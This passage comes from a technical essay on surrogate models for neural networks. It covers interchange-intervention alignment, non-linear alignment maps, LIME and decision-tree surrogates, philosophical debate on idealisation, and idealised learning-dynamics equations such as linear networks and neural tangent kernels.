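No alignment map can score above 13. After an interchange, the network's output depends only on the activations from the base and the source. Since (1,0) and (0,1) produce the same activations, replacing one with the other in either role can't change the output. With base (1,1), the surrogate outputs 1 for source (1,0) and 0 for source (0,1), so the network must get one of these wrong. With source (1,1), the same happens for the bases (0,1) and (1,0). Four more pairs have (1,0) or (0,1) in both roles. The surrogate outputs 1 on one of them and 0 on the rest, but the network must give the same output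 on all four, so it gets at least one wrong, for a total of at least three errors.

A second network has hidden units h1 = p and h2 = q and the same output rule as the first. After an interchange on h1, it adds the source's p to the base's q and outputs 1 only if both are 1, as the surrogate does. It therefore agrees with the surrogate on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs. The first and second networks give the same output for every input, so only the interventions distinguish them.

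The choice of inputs matters too. If somebody tests the averaging network only on (0,0) and (1,1), all four pairs agree and the surrogate seems perfect. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* discusses a similar case, in which a simplified model meets the formal condition as long as the two inputs are always equal, but makes a wrong prediction for (1,0). The post rejects the defence that the model is a valid abstraction for the inputs it covers, because people study a network's workings partly to predict what it will do on other inputs.

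### Variables that several neurons share

The averaging network loses the information about p, but other networks keep it without storing it in a single neuron. An example in Geiger and colleagues' theory paper rotates p and q by 20 degrees and stores the result in two neurons. The input (1,0) gives activations of about 0.94 and −0.34, and (0,1) gives 0.34 and 0.94. Later steps undo the rotation and output 1 if p and q sum to 2.

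With base (0,1) and source (1,0) again, overwriting only the first neuron gives activations of 0.94 and 0.94. The later steps turn these into a sum of about 1.77, so the output is 0 and the AND surrogate seems to fail. But if the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are p and q. She then replaces the first coordinate with the source's value, 1, rotates the result forward and puts it into the network. The activations become 1.28 and 0.60, the sum is 2, and the output is 1, as in the surrogate.

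In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method from the same research group, learns one. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation of one layer until interchanging a chosen number of the rotated coordinates has the effect that the surrogate implies. The rotation then becomes part of the alignment map. Because the rotation is trained to produce agreement on a set of pairs, a high score on those pairs is weak evidence, and researchers have to measure accuracy on other pairs.

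### Several surrogates can pass

More than one surrogate can get a perfect score on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wrote down two sequences of logic gates for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to the gates. Both sequences matched the network, in 159 ways altogether, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

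They also worked in the other direction, starting with 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR without the rest. They could read each part as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. These readings have less bearing on transfer than the 159 alignments, because a reading only had to fit the activations of a part running alone, while the alignments passed interventions on the network itself.

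Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. A language model learns far more tasks, but nobody can list its alignments to check whether the extra tasks reduce their number.

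How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But explanations that differ only in location don't necessarily conflict. In the network with H1 = 2X and H2 = H1 + 1, the surrogate's variable S matches H1 under the mapping S = 3 × H1 and H2 under the mapping S = 3 × H2 − 3. Both alignments satisfy the condition because the same information passes through both variables.

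Different algorithms conflict as accounts of how the network computes XOR, so a researcher who claims mechanistic faithfulness for one of them has to explain why she rejects the others. Méloux and colleagues doubt that she can choose by simplicity, since that would mean dismissing an explanation for having one more node than its rival. But two surrogates with perfect scores must agree about any interchange that both cover. If both assign a variable to the same neurons, both give the network's output for any base and source. The prediction "swapping these activations will change the answer to 1" is therefore safe even when more than one algorithm fits the network. The surrogates can still disagree about activations that no input produces, and researchers can't use the score to choose between them in those cases.

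### A flexible enough map fits almost anything

The definition of abstraction does not require an alignment map to be a rotation. We can see the effect of allowing other maps by changing the averaging network slightly, so that h1 = h2 = 0.51p + 0.49q. The network still answers all four inputs correctly, but (1,0) now gives 0.51 and (0,1) gives 0.49, so we can tell from the activations which input it received.

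A non-linear map can exploit this to make all 16 pairs agree. It sends the activations for each input (p, q) to the point (p, q), so 0.51 and 0.51 become (1,0), and 0.49 and 0.49 become (0,1). For base (0,1) and source (1,0), replacing the first coordinate gives (1,1). The inverse map sends this point to the activations that the network has on the input (1,1), and the network outputs 1. No rotation can do this, because rotating, replacing a coordinate and rotating back leaves h1 + h2 between its values on the two inputs, and neither value exceeds 1.02.

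The network has hardly changed. It still adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The map combines the source's p with the base's q, then sets the network's activations to those for a complete new input. The predictions about this strange intervention are all true, but anyone who knows the network's output for (1,1) could have made them without a surrogate.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this trick works very widely. If the map may be any invertible function of each layer, then any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that meets five assumptions, at least for interventions whose values come from running the systems on inputs:

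- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The averaging network was an exception only because it gave (1,0) and (0,1) the same activations. Large networks rarely lose information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, almost surely gives different inputs different activations when its weights are still random, if we ignore rounding.

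A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the paper also tests this in experiments. In one, a small network compared two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. One surrogate has a variable for each pair that records whether its two objects are equal. With rotations, the accuracy for this surrogate fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop with rotations doesn't show that the variables disappear after the early layers. The most complex map also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

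The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the right answer is Juana. The surrogate chooses the answer using one variable, which records whether the first name is the giver's. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an accuracy of 100% on untrained models of every size. For the two smallest models, which never learn the task, accuracy was lower after training. If a map finds the surrogate's variable more easily in random weights than in trained ones, its accuracy doesn't measure what the model has learned.

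The result had a few exceptions. When they repeated the experiment with five differently seeded versions of the largest model, even the complex maps failed on one version, which they attribute to poor training of the map. A surrogate for the matching task that copied the first object into its variable also stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit this surrogate when trained on only 1,000 examples, but not when trained on 1.28 million.

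### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. With rotations, the accuracy on the largest Pythia model roughly followed the model's own progress at the task and came close to perfect only after full training, as one would hope for a measure of the model's workings.

But allowing only rotations assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store each variable in one direction, or a few directions, in the space of activations. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found variables stored in other ways, which rotations alone would miss. In the theory paper, Geiger and colleagues do not want to build the hypothesis into the definition of abstraction, and would treat each way of dividing up a network as a claim to test by experiment. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more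 convincing but admit that they cannot justify this formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute something to the answer.

The more promising reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model had learned something that also works for other names.

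"Unseen" therefore has to mean unseen in the respect the conclusion concerns. To conclude that a model tracks who gave what to whom, a researcher needs new names. For a claim about addition in general, she needs new numbers and perhaps new phrasings of the question. She can also fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If that map scores as well, the map's score on the trained network is not evidence about that network.

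*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that builds in some of this caution. Teams submit a map and a location in a language model, and the organisers check whether interventions there have the effects that a given surrogate implies. For the task with two names, the final test is hidden from participants and uses names and objects that appear in none of the public training or test data. Only one team entered this part of the competition, and it made significant gains with non-linear methods. Gains on such a test are much harder to explain as memorised detail, although the test covers only sentences of one pattern.

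### Training a network to satisfy the condition

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts the network to fit a surrogate, whereas the methods so far looked for a surrogate and a map that fit a fixed network. The researcher first chooses a surrogate and decides which neurons should correspond to each of its variables. At each training step, she runs the network on a source input, swaps the activations of those neurons into a run on a base input, and compares the output with the surrogate's output after the corresponding swap. Training reduces the gap by changing the network's weights, including those that produced the source activations. The loss is the sum of these gaps over pairs of inputs. If it reaches zero over all pairs, the surrogate's outputs match the network's under every such swap.

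They demonstrate this on another network for AND. It outputs 1 when h1 + h2 exceeds 1, where h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q and h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q. It answers all four inputs correctly, but it also agrees with the surrogate on only 13 of 16 pairs for V1 and 13 of 16 for V2. One training step raises the weight of p in h1 to about 0.50 and the weight of q in h2 to about 0.55, and slightly lowers the threshold. The network then agrees with the surrogate on all pairs, and its answers to the four ordinary inputs stay the same.

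The method also works on larger networks. In one of three tasks, a network receives four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the others it must report. A 0, 1, 2 or 3 points to the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 to the bottom left, and a 7, 8 or 9 to the bottom right. The surrogate has a variable for each digit and looks up the answer. Across the three tasks, networks trained with interchange interventions matched their surrogates more closely than networks trained in other ways that used the same knowledge, and they did better on tests of whether they had learned a general solution.

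These results show that ordinary kinds of networks can satisfy the condition without losing accuracy. Such networks are useful for checking methods of interpretation, because their makers know which variables a method should find. But the results don't show that a network trained in the ordinary way on the same task has the same structure. In the AND example, the weights from before and after the extra step give the same answers, so training on answers alone could have produced either set.

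Training a network to match a surrogate also produces a different network. If a company deployed the new network, its engineers could use the surrogate to predict the effects of the swaps that the training covered. To find out whether the surrogate matches the original network, they would still have to run the interventions on both and compare the outputs.

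## Surrogates fitted to the network's outputs

Interchange interventions require access to a network's activations, which an outside auditor or a bank's customer rarely has. A surrogate fitted only to the network's outputs doesn't require this access. It can predict those outputs well, but by itself it is not evidence of how the network computes them.

### Trees, rule lists and students

A global surrogate approximates the network across the whole range of inputs it is likely to receive. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, writes the goal as M(x) ≈ f(x), where f is the original model and M is the surrogate. To build a decision tree, a researcher treats the network's answers as correct labels. An algorithm searches for the question about the input that best separates the answers, such as whether a loan applicant earns more than 30,000 a year. It splits the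 inputs by that question and repeats the search within each group, until nearly all the inputs in each group have the same answer or the tree reaches a size limit. A rule list arranges similar questions as a sequence of if-then statements. In knowledge distillation, a smaller model called the student learns from the outputs of the original, called the teacher. Students are not always easy to understand, and Páez mentions a shallow network that was still a black box after being distilled from a deep one.

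One of Páez's examples is a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. The forest sorted patients into high and low risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but people who used it correctly answered more questions about which groups were at risk than people who used a rule list. One weakness of trees is that a different question near the top changes everything below it, and several quite different trees may match the original model about equally well.

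### How LIME fits a line around one input

A local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of a single input. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain the network's output for an input x, LIME makes many altered copies of x, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the network on each copy z and gives more weight to copies that are closer to x. Then it looks for the simple model g that minimises

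Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. Usually g is linear, so each feature of the input gets one coefficient, and LIME presents the features with the largest coefficients as the ones that mattered.

Suppose that a bank's network gives a score of 1 to applicants who have both a job (J = 1) and a clean repayment record (R = 1), and 0 to everyone else. An applicant has both. LIME can alter one feature or both, and we halve the weight for each alteration. With only two features we can leave out the penalty. The best line is then

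g = 0.67J + 0.67R − 0.44.

| J | R | Weight | Network | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.44 |

The line accounts for 80% of the weighted variation in the network's scores, but it misses the interaction between the two features. It adds 0.67 to anyone's score for having a job, whereas the network adds 1 for people with a clean record and nothing for people without one.

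The coefficients also depend on the size of the neighbourhood, even though the network stays the same. If all four rows count equally, each coefficient is 0.5. If LIME never changes both features at once, the line J + R − 1 fits the remaining three rows perfectly, and each coefficient is 1. With more features, LIME can test only a sample of the possible copies, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a further source of uncertainty.

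### The same outputs always give the same surrogate

The bank's network computes J AND R, so it could be either of the two AND networks from the previous section. One has a separate hidden unit for each input, and the other stores the average of the inputs in both units. Both networks give the same scores to all four kinds of applicant, so LIME fits the same line to both.

A tree also gives no evidence about which of the two networks the bank has, since the tree is the same for both. It might first test whether the applicant has a job and, if so, whether the record is clean. If an applicant has a clean record but no job, forcing the result of the first test to "yes" makes the tree give a score of 1. Overwriting the first unit with 1 has the same effect in the network with separate units, but nothing in the averaging network corresponds to the forced result.

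This argument applies to any surrogate fitted only to inputs and outputs, however well it matches them. If two networks compute the same function and a claim about internals is true of only one of them, the surrogate cannot settle the claim. Such a surrogate lacks an alignment map. A researcher can still propose one afterwards and test it with interchange interventions, using the tree as a hypothesis. The evidence then comes from those interventions, and a tree she had invented would have served equally well as the hypothesis.

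### Claims about inputs

Interventions on inputs are usually trivial to align. Changing an applicant's job status is the same intervention in the bank's network and in the tree, because both take job status as an input. A surrogate can support claims such as "without a job, this applicant would have been refused", which anyone who can run the network can check. For images, LIME's features are patches, so one also has to specify what "removing" a patch does to the pixels.

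Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, explains why these causal claims are much easier to test than causal claims in medicine. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, and can never be sure of having found every hidden common cause. If a model is deterministic, doesn't change between queries and takes little compute to run, a researcher can alter one input and observe the result. Some alterations make little sense, though. Watson cites Hooker and Mentch's example of a method that varies pregnancy independently of sex and so runs the model on inputs describing pregnant men. The results are true of the model, but they reveal little about how it behaves on real patients.

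Conclusions drawn from a surrogate about a region of inputs are only as reliable as the surrogate's agreement with the network in that region. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits the total error of a linear explanation into the average error inside its region and the average error outside, each multiplied by the share of inputs that fall there. An explanation can therefore be nearly perfect in the region where it was fitted but useless for most inputs. For example, if 5% of inputs lie inside the region, with an average error of 0.01, and the average error outside is 0.5, the total error is about 0.48.

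A local explanation can be wrong about other cases, but people are often tempted to apply it to them because "refused for lack of a job" sounds like a rule. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used LIME's explanations alone to predict a classifier's decisions on three sets of credit data, and the false positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. All the other methods in the comparison had a rate of zero, as would any method that guarantees that its explanations hold for every case they cover.

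### Agreement with the network and agreement with the data

Even a correct claim about how a network responds to its inputs may be false of the world. Watson describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra attention kept more of them alive. A surrogate in which asthma lowers the predicted risk would describe the model correctly, but a hospital that therefore gave asthma patients less care would put them in danger.

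Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how far the two kinds of accuracy can diverge. For each of two data sets, he trained a small neural network, a linear baseline fitted directly to the data, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. He scored output agreement as

λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

which is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is the same measure applied to the true outcomes.

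| Data | Agreement λ | Baseline R² | Network R² | Surrogate R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial data followed the curve y = x sin(x) plus noise, with x between −4 and 4. No straight line comes close to this curve, so both linear models failed. On the insurance data, the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted the actual costs worse than the baseline did. It did not capture whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model. Eshbaugh mentions several cases of a surrogate predicting worse than a baseline, but his results show this only on the insurance data.

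That gap is surprisingly large. If both linear models are exact least-squares fits, scored on the data used to fit them, the difference between their predictions is the best linear fit to the network's errors. The surrogate's R² can then fall below the baseline's by at most the share of variation that the network leaves unexplained, which is 0.13. For the gap to reach 0.11, nearly all of the network's error would have to be a linear function of the inputs, and good training should have removed most of such an error. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the models were trained or from testing them on separate data. The general point doesn't depend on the gap's size, because λ doesn't measure agreement with the true outcomes.

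A third experiment, on California house prices, bears more directly on transfer. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income range and then tested on the two ends. Agreement was about 0.65 in the middle and at the top, but only 0.29 at the bottom, so a score from one part of the range did not guarantee a similar score in another. At the top, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. This doesn't help anyone trying to understand the network, because a good surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes.

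### Whether these surrogates are good idealisations

Scientists learn from models they know to be false, such as the model of a gas whose molecules never interact. Philosophers disagree about whether a surrogate's mistakes are excusable in the same way.

Páez thinks simple global surrogates provide a limited kind of understanding. He uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses to compute that function, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A surrogate gives information only about the function. Understanding the surrogate means being able to use it, for instance to work out what would have changed the output. A patient can learn from the diabetes tree that lower cholesterol and less smoking would together affect how the model classifies her. Páez requires that a surrogate match the original model reasonably well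 and that user studies confirm people understand it. He adds that surrogates are inadequate for developers who want to intervene on the algorithm.

This agrees with the argument from the two AND networks. But Páez also quotes Bastani and colleagues' claim that a close surrogate "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model". That is true if "computation" means the function the model computes, but the tree for the bank's network is a counterexample if it means the steps the model takes to compute it.

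Páez denies that surrogates are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Galilean idealisations simplify a problem until better methods allow scientists to put the details back, but a surrogate with all its details restored would be the original model. Minimalist idealisations, which he calls Aristotelian, keep only the factors that make a difference, so scientists have to identify those factors correctly. Páez argues that many surrogates with different features can match a model equally well, so there are no grounds for saying that any one of them contains the true factors.

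The philosopher Will Fleisher defends LIME as an idealised model of another model. Critics call its explanations rationalisations, because LIME's line computes something different from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both points but replies that they also apply to the ideal gas law, which still helps people understand gases. He sees the same virtues in LIME, whose models are simple, mark some features as making no difference, and isolate the pattern that a user cares about. An applicant usually wants to know what a small change in her circumstances would do, so a model that ignores large changes may suit her.

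Fleisher can therefore answer Páez's argument from multiple surrogates, since different models can isolate different patterns in the same system. Páez objects that local explanations are piecemeal correlations, which users cannot extend to other cases without a picture of the whole. In the bank's case, the line fitted to single changes supports both views. The applicant can correctly infer from it that she would lose the loan if she lost her job, but it would mislead an applicant who had neither a job nor a clean record.

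*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) argues that Fleisher shows what LIME aims to do but not whether it succeeds. Some idealisations fail, as when a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution simplified its calculations by assuming that emissions from roads spread only 5 kilometres, and so attributed too much of the pollution to farms. To apply Sullivan's framework, a researcher asks what purpose an explanation serves, what kind of idealisation would serve it, which test the surrogate must pass, and whether users understand its limits.

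For minimalist idealisation, she proposes several tests. The strictest requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original model on every input. In a comparison she cites, the best method reached only about 85%, and LIME often scored lower. Fleisher can fairly object that this test is too strict, because a simple surrogate that passed it would make the original unnecessary.

Sullivan's elimination test is more useful. It removes any or all of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the original model's decision stays the same. Suppose a network approves anyone who has a job or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Removing either one changes nothing, so a linear surrogate fitted to single changes gives both a coefficient of zero. Removing both leads to a refusal, so the explanation fails the test.

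Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide credit among features, fail as minimalist idealisations. This goes somewhat beyond her evidence, because she knows of no experiment that has applied the elimination test. She relies instead on agreement scores and on work by Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that hid their most important feature from both methods. She also assumes that minimalist idealisation is the goal. Fleisher could say that LIME deliberately leaves out real influences to focus on small changes, so the relevant test is whether small changes have the predicted effects.

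Either test requires running the original model on altered inputs. A bank can rerun its network on a changed application in a fraction of a second, but nobody can rerun the evolution of bats. This difference weakens another part of Fleisher's defence, his argument that we can trust LIME's models on the same grounds as scientific models in general, whose targets we often cannot understand in any other way. Failing to check an explanation in this way is therefore harder to excuse than failing to test a model in biology.

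Sullivan suggests that combining LIME, SHAP and other methods might work where each method alone fails, since Slack and colleagues found that an attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP. Combining them could make claims about inputs more reliable, but it would not help with claims about internals, because every method that uses only inputs and outputs gives the same results for both AND networks.

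## Idealised equations for trained networks

Theorists who study how networks learn simplify a network until they can solve its equations. The resulting surrogate has variables for the weights, unlike a tree fitted to the network's answers. Manipulating such a surrogate is purely conceptual, like varying the length of a pendulum on paper.

### How a two-layer linear network learns

The best-known example leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers. In the smallest case the network has one weight per layer and computes y = b × a × x. Its output depends only on the product u = ab, so one weight would have been enough, but two weights learn differently from one. Suppose that x has variance 1 and that its correlation with the desired output is s. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. For very small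 steps,

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the unit of time. The larger one weight is, the faster the other changes. If the weights start equal they stay equal, and u obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and slows down again as u approaches s. The time u takes to grow from u0 to uf is

t = (τ/2s) ln[uf(s − u0) / (u0(s − uf))].

If τ = 1, u0 = 0.01, and learning counts as done when u reaches 95% of s, then learning takes about 1.12 units of time for s = 4 and about 2.06 for s = 2.

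Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a large linear network can behave like many copies of this equation. The correlations between its inputs and outputs form a matrix, which breaks down into pairs of directions, one in the inputs and one in the outputs, each pair with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the weights start small and balanced between the layers, the network learns each pair separately, starting with the strongest. They also compared the theory with a nonlinear network and warned that the match was likely to depend on the problem. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) nevertheless used linear networks to account for how people acquire concepts, which earlier researchers had simulated with nonlinear ones.

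### The retraining experiment

Halving s from 4 to 2 multiplies the learning time by 1.84. This suggests that if a feature had been half as strongly correlated with the right answer in the training data, a real, nonlinear network would have taken nearly twice as long to learn it. Researchers can't test this by overwriting activations in the trained network, because s describes the training data. They have to train the network again, from the same starting weights and with the same learning rate, on data in which only that correlation is weaker. They also have to decide what in the network corresponds to u. The feature's strength in the network's output is easy to measure, but that measurement doesn't show which hidden units produce it.

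Nam, Fonseca and colleagues came close to this experiment in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). They gave a network 32 random bits and a label naming one of five tasks. Each task had three relevant bits, and the network had to report whether the number of 1s among them was even or odd. The kth task appeared with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.6. In the surrogate, each task has a ready-made function that gives the right answer, multiplied by two weights a and b, so only the product ab has to grow. The task's frequency takes the place of s.

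A real network must also learn to compute the function, which takes time. Nam and colleagues therefore slowed the equation down by a factor of 22, which they fitted to a network trained on a single task. With that one constant, the equation predicted when each of the five tasks would emerge in a separately trained network with 1,000 hidden units. The equation implies that the fifth task takes about 13 times as long as the first. They also trained a transformer on tasks whose frequencies fell off as 1/k^1.9. The time each task took to reach 5% of full strength grew as k^1.9, as the equation implies.

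This is good evidence, because the constant came from a different network and the researchers chose the frequencies themselves. They compared tasks within one training run instead of changing one task's frequency and retraining, but the tasks differed only in frequency and the choice of bits. The two-layer network spreads each task over several neurons that learn at different speeds, so it took longer to finish learning than the surrogate's single curve predicts. A prediction of when learning starts therefore transfers better here than a prediction of when it reaches 95%.

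The success also depended on giving the surrogate the right functions. A plain linear network would imply that none of these tasks is ever learned. Whether three random bits contain an even number of 1s is uncorrelated with any single bit, so s would be 0.

More recent work starts from the nonlinear network itself. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions, trained by gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. The first r layers start with small weights of size ε, and the output stays near zero for a while before it changes quickly. Let Γ be the length of the vector of correlations between the inputs and the target. The wait is proportional to

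- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- (1/Γ) × log(1/ε) for r = 2,
- (1/Γ) × 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more.

Halving Γ should therefore roughly double the wait, if the rest of the problem stays comparable. With four small layers, starting from weights ten times smaller should make the wait a hundred times longer. For each r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the waits at the other values. The predictions closely matched the networks' waits over 12 random starts. For this comparison they did change a training condition and train again, but they varied ε rather than the strength of a feature.

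Their theory also shows how easily s can be misaligned. With a single output, the network starts learning all the target's features together, because Γ is the length of the sum of their contributions. Suppose two features contribute 4 and 2 in perpendicular directions. Then Γ is √20, or about 4.47. Halving the stronger contribution reduces Γ to about 2.83, which delays the first learning of both features by a factor of about 1.58. Someone who matched s to the stronger feature would expect a delay by a factor of 1.84 for that feature and none for the other. The error comes from assuming that each feature of the target has its own pair of directions, not from the linear theory, in which a network with one output also has only one pair to learn.

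### How far the linear equations carry over

In one setting, results about the linear network provably transfer to a nonlinear one. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) considers two-layer networks with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and without biases, the constants that units usually add to their inputs. For every input x, the data must contain −x equally often, with the opposite target. These networks then learn exactly as linear networks do, but at half the speed, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and the second part cancels out between x and −x. If the product starts at the same effective strength, the times of 1.12 and 2.06 become 2.23 and 4.12, and halving s still multiplies the time by 1.84. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) had derived a similar result, but only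 for the beginning of training and in a network whose second layer stayed fixed.

The theorem is exact because the network is so limited in the nonlinear functions it can represent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the only functions with this symmetry that a two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent are linear, so it fails on a nonlinear target of that kind just as the linear network does. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in which ReLU networks with biases also learn much like linear ones, but it does not prove this.

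Other changes break the relation between strength and time even in linear networks. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds that when the inputs are correlated with one another, the separate equations no longer hold and the order of learning may depend on the path training takes. It also shows that a network with small starting weights can turn them towards the right directions before its loss (its error on the training data) changes. A researcher who timed the retraining experiment by watching the loss would miss this.

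The choice of training procedure matters more. Some developers now replace ordinary gradient descent with Muon, which evens out the sizes of the changes in different directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version in which all directions grow at the same rate, so the weaker ones finish first. Learning time is then proportional to √s instead of 1/s, so halving s shortens learning time by about 29%, whereas under gradient descent it nearly doubles it. The counterfactual about a real network must therefore specify the training procedure as well as the data.

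### Networks of infinite width

Another idealisation keeps the nonlinear functions but makes every hidden layer infinitely wide. This simplifies the equations because the wider the layer, the less training changes what each hidden unit computes. Suppose n hidden units compute w_i × x, where each w_i starts at around 1, and the output adds them with fixed signs of +1 or −1 and divides by √n. To raise the output by 4x, gradient descent moves each w_i by 4/√n in the direction of its unit's sign. That is 0.4 for 100 units, 0.04 for 10,000 and 0.004 for a million.

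Jacot and colleagues turned this into a general description in 2018. Because the weights hardly move, the output is nearly a linear function of their changes, and it learns according to

df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x_i) × (y_i − f(x_i)).

The sum runs over the training examples x_i with their targets y_i. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x_i) measures how much a training step on x_i changes the output for x. In an infinitely wide network, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine K, and it stays fixed throughout training.

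Suppose a researcher asks how a network would have performed if it had never learned a certain hidden feature. In the equations for a and b, she can hold a at its starting value of 0.1 and let only b learn. For s = 4, the time to reach 95% rises from 1.12 to about 299. This answers her question, though the answer may be wrong for a real network. In the infinite-width equation, only the outputs change during training, so there is no learned feature to remove. She could freeze the whole hidden layer in the example above, which would stop learning altogether, but that would remove countless tiny weight changes rather than a feature. Even if the equation matched every output of a finite network throughout training, it would still have no variable for the feature.

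Real networks can come close to this description or depart far from it. Chizat and colleagues called training in which the weights barely move "lazy" in 2019, and width is only one of its causes. The two-weight network has only one hidden unit, but its training is lazy if a starts at 10 and b at 0. Gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, so for s = 4 the weights end at about 10.01 and 0.40. The kernel, which here is (a² + b²) times the product of the two inputs, grows by only 0.3%. If both weights start at 0.1, they end at 2 and the kernel grows 400-fold. The fixed kernel therefore describes only the first case, although ab ends at 4 in both.

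Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*, review solutions for larger linear networks that show the same pattern. Balanced layers lead to feature learning, while imbalanced ones lead to lazy training, in which mostly the lighter layer changes. They urge theorists to work out what layered linear models explain before turning to nonlinear functions. This is sensible advice on what to study first, since a phenomenon that also appears in a linear network doesn't need a nonlinear function, though a real network could still produce it in another way.

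*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer in which only the biases are trained. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value on any training input, training reduces to fitting a linear model whose features are the patterns of active units. The share of units that switch approaches zero as the network widens, and the paper's experiments agree with this. In narrower networks, the switches noticeably affected training. To check whether the linear model applies to a particular network, one can count the switches during training, which is more direct than comparing final outputs.

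### Gaussian process surrogates

Infinite width also simplifies networks before training, when the outputs of many randomly initialised networks follow a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs for any two inputs vary together. Theorists can derive this kernel from the architecture, but in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022) instead fitted it to the predictions of finite networks. In one experiment they trained 20 networks on sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Kernels fitted later in training contained a wider range of frequencies, which matches the earlier finding that ReLU networks learn low frequencies first.

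A fitted kernel describes how a family of networks tends to behave. Li and colleagues also used theirs to predict which architectures would generalise well, a prediction one can test by changing the architecture and training new networks. But they treated the networks as black boxes, so a frequency in the kernel, like a coefficient in LIME's linear model, doesn't correspond to any particular hidden units.

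### Learning rates that carry over to wider networks

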